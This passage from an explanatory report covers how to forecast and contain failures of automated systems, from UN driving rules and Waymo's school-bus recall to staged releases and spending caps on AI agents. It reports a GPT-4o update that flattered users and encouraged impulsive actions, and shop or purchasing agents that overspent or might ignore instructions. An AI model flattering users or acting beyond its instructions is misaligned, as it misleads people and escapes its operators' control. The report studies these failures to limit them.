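where g sets the speed of adjustment. If g is 0.05, each miss lowers a by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.5 points. If a starts at 10%, the average miss rate after T trips is guaranteed to be within 19/T of the target. After 1,000 trips it will be between 8.1% and 11.9%, even if the weather, the traffic and the city have all changed in ways nobody foresaw.

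This guarantee holds under unforeseen change, but it limits only the long-run average. The misses may all occur in the first days of snow, when passengers most need a reliable estimate. The method can also meet its target by making the margin infinite, which makes the estimate useless. After three misses in a row from the starting point, a falls below zero, and the margin stays infinite until enough successes have raised a again. The method also adjusts to each change only after the company has seen the outcome, which is acceptable for late arrivals but not for collisions.

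## What is required in practice before and after release?

New international rules on automated driving allow manufacturers to use simulation as evidence of safety but set no numerical limit on a simulator's errors. Manufacturers have to document what their simulator can and cannot show, combine simulation with track and road tests, and monitor the cars after release.

### The UN rules on automated driving

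WP.29, the UN's forum of vehicle regulators, adopted two texts on 24 June 2026. They have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties and have different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Status in early December 2026 | formally still a draft | established on 24 June 2026 |
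| Who reviews the evidence | a government approval authority | an assessor chosen under national rules |
| Effect | members that apply it recognise each other's approvals | each member decides how much to put into its own law |

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of treaty members object. The official notice, dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month for the rules to enter into force, which was too early for Regulation 185.

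Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the other text, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of the forum's session reports. The text doesn't change any country's law by itself. The law firm Sidley Austin considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

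The main document a manufacturer submits is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must describe the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic the car is meant to drive in. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

The manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible before a simulated result can count. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft required the manufacturer to state what the simulator is suitable for, its assumptions and its sources of uncertainty. It also required numerical estimates of the simulator's error and an explanation of any discrepancies between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so benefits from such a requirement. An amendment of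 10 June, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, added a paragraph on documenting the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

| What the manufacturer has to show | Numerical limit in the rules |
|---|---|
| How large the simulator's errors are | none; quality must suit the risk involved |
| That the tests cover the operating conditions | none; the manufacturer proposes a measure and a target |
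| That the car drives at least as well as a competent human | none; no maximum crash rate |

The second row comes from Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, which quotes Regulation 185. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". Assessors then judge whether simulation, track and road tests together provide enough coverage. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, presents this as a pass-or-fail requirement. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the rules told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring.

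There are good reasons not to set a single accuracy limit. London points out that a simulator's accuracy depends on how engineers configure it, which makes simulators hard to compare. A limit could also apply to the wrong property. In the small-car experiment, the simulated car's movement was clearly wrong, but most of the misleading verdicts came from the simulated sensor data.

The disadvantage is that much depends on the assessor. Two authorities could reach different decisions from the same error estimates, and under the 1958 Agreement a lenient approval in one country can allow cars onto another's roads. Assessors can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, and the forum is still writing guidance on how to interpret the rules. A British paper of 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment instructions.

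According to guidance from the University of York, simulation is well suited to showing that a car can handle known triggers of failure but less suited to unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Even those tests can miss a great deal, so the UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars in use, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

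Crashes are rare, so monitoring also has to track earlier warning signs. In October, the European Commission told the working group about research on such signs, using recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Either measure could miss a car that breaks a safety rule while nobody is in its way.

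### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis had this kind of fault. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car passing one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo found a software problem that made its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on.

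Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said updates had fixed the problem. According to Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, the district had recorded 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Nobody was injured.

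Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. A software recall does not necessarily take cars off the road, and Waymo said it had already made the needed changes. An earlier recall of 1,212 cars, over collisions with gates and chains, came in May 2025, six months after the update that fixed the fault.

The incidents show that Waymo's checks before release did not prevent the fault, and that its first assurance to the district was wrong. They are weaker evidence about the 17 November update, because neither Axios nor Wessling gives the dates of the five later incidents. We also don't know how many stopped buses the cars met, so we can't calculate a failure rate or check the comparison with human drivers. If human drivers wrongly passed one stopped bus in 500 (an invented figure), Waymo would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to show, by the rule of three, that its cars were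 no worse.

Neither account mentions simulation. Waymo may never have simulated this situation, or its simulated buses may have differed from real ones in some important way. The test may also have counted a car as successful once it stopped, without checking whether it stayed stopped. The published facts fit all three explanations, and each would need a different fix.

Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but that record could not have revealed its cars' illegal passes, because a pass that hits nobody doesn't change the number. Outsiders with cameras played a large part in exposing the fault.

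### A ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o shows that even a test with real users can miss a serious fault. The company explained what happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

The update reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main training signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

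Offline tests looked good before release, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague warning and released the new version. By 27 April the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

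The A/B tests measured user approval, which was the wrong outcome. They already involved real people and real conversations, so a more realistic simulation would not have fixed this. Users often like agreement, and the update had trained the model on a similar approval signal, so a rise in approval was poor evidence that the answers were better. OpenAI also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, which made flattery more harmful.

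OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results are good. That gives testers' judgement more weight, but somebody still has to notice the fault.

### Limiting where the system operates

Even if developers cannot forecast every failure, they can limit the damage, for example by keeping the system out of situations they haven't tested. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, argues that a car tested only in Greenwich and Coventry should not be approved for a route in Milton Keynes. It says roads vary too much for approvals that let a car go anywhere.

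The Austin school district requested a limit of this kind when it asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined because it trusted its software update. The limit would have prevented most of these incidents whether or not the update worked.

A limit works only if something detects when the system is about to cross it. The invented chatbot fails on 1% of routine requests and 15% of hard ones, so it fails 6.6% of the time when 40 of every 100 requests are hard. If the developer adds a filter that sends hard requests to human staff but misses one in ten, the chatbot receives 60 routine requests and four hard ones, and its failure rate falls to 1.9%. The filter could miss up to a quarter of the hard requests and the developer would still keep a promise of at most 3%. The developer then only has to forecast how well the filter works, which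 is easier to test than every answer the chatbot might give.

Conditions can also change while the system is running. A car can be designed not to start a trip in snow, but snow may begin halfway through. Regulation 185 therefore calls for evidence about conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the operating domain. The limit also has to be enforced by something other than the system's instructions. Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

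### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a new system to a small share of users first and expand only if the results are acceptable. Before the launch, the developer should set the rule for stopping, because bad results are tempting to explain away afterward.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and its developer accepts a failure rate of 0.1%. The first stage covers 1,000 conversations and stops early at four failures. The second covers 10,000 and stops early at 17. If failures are independent, the chances of stopping early are as follows.

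| True failure rate | Stop in the first stage | Stop in the second stage, if it gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (acceptable) | 2% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 14% | 78% |
| 1% | 99% | almost 100% |

With a failure rate of 1%, the fourth failure would come after about 400 conversations on average. An immediate full release would have caused about 1,000 failures a day. The first stage is poor at detecting a failure rate of 0.2%, but missing it also does less harm while the stage is small.

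These probabilities hold only if the developer sees each failure at once. If nobody counts flattery as a failure, the rule will never stop a flattering model. If complaints take a week to arrive, a one-day stage will end before any arrive. Some effects appear only at full scale, as in the traffic experiment where warning a quarter of the agents shortened journeys but warning all of them made journeys longer.

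Stopping a deployment also requires a way to restore the previous version. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because the model ran on servers the company controlled. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

### Capping the cost of a failure

Some losses can be capped however often the system fails. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy office supplies with a payment card, and the bank refuses any purchase that would take the day's total above $500. The most the agent can spend is

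number of agents × daily limit × days until someone intervenes.

If one agent goes wrong on a Friday and nobody checks its account until Monday morning, this is 1 × $500 × 3 = $1,500. The figure is the same whether the agent misunderstood an order, fell for a fraud or ignored its instructions, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how likely any of these are. Instructing the agent to spend at most $500 would not give the same guarantee, because the agent might not obey.

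A spending limit on an agent's card covers only payments made with that card. One of Andon Labs' shop agents sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and a spending limit would have allowed the sale because no money left the account. The company would need a separate limit on what the agent can promise. A small purchase can also do more harm than it costs, for example if the agent spends $200 advertising a false medical claim.

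Limits on individual agents also help little when many fail together. Suppose the company runs 2,000 such agents, each normally spends $20 a day, and an agent that fails wastes its full $500. The table compares two ways each agent could fail on 1% of days.

| | Agents fail independently | One fault affects all agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pattern | about 20 failures every day | 2,000 failures on one day in 100 |
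| Average loss per day | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss on a very bad day | about $20,000 | $1 million |
| The same with a shared daily limit of $100,000 | about $20,000 | at most $100,000 |

Testing agents one at a time would give the same failure rate in both columns. The shared limit leaves room for the $40,000 of normal spending and cuts the worst loss by 90%, although it also blocks useful purchases once the agents reach it. It covers only the company's own accounts. If hundreds of companies use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, each company can stay within its limit while the total loss is very large. Large numbers of trading agents have already bought the same token within an hour, using accounts that were each too small to matter alone.

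Some harms can't be limited by capping a sum of money. Backups can limit the damage when an agent deletes files, but nothing can make a leaked medical record private again. Halving a car's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so a speed limit makes injuries less severe, but a slow car can still kill a child who has just stepped off a bus.
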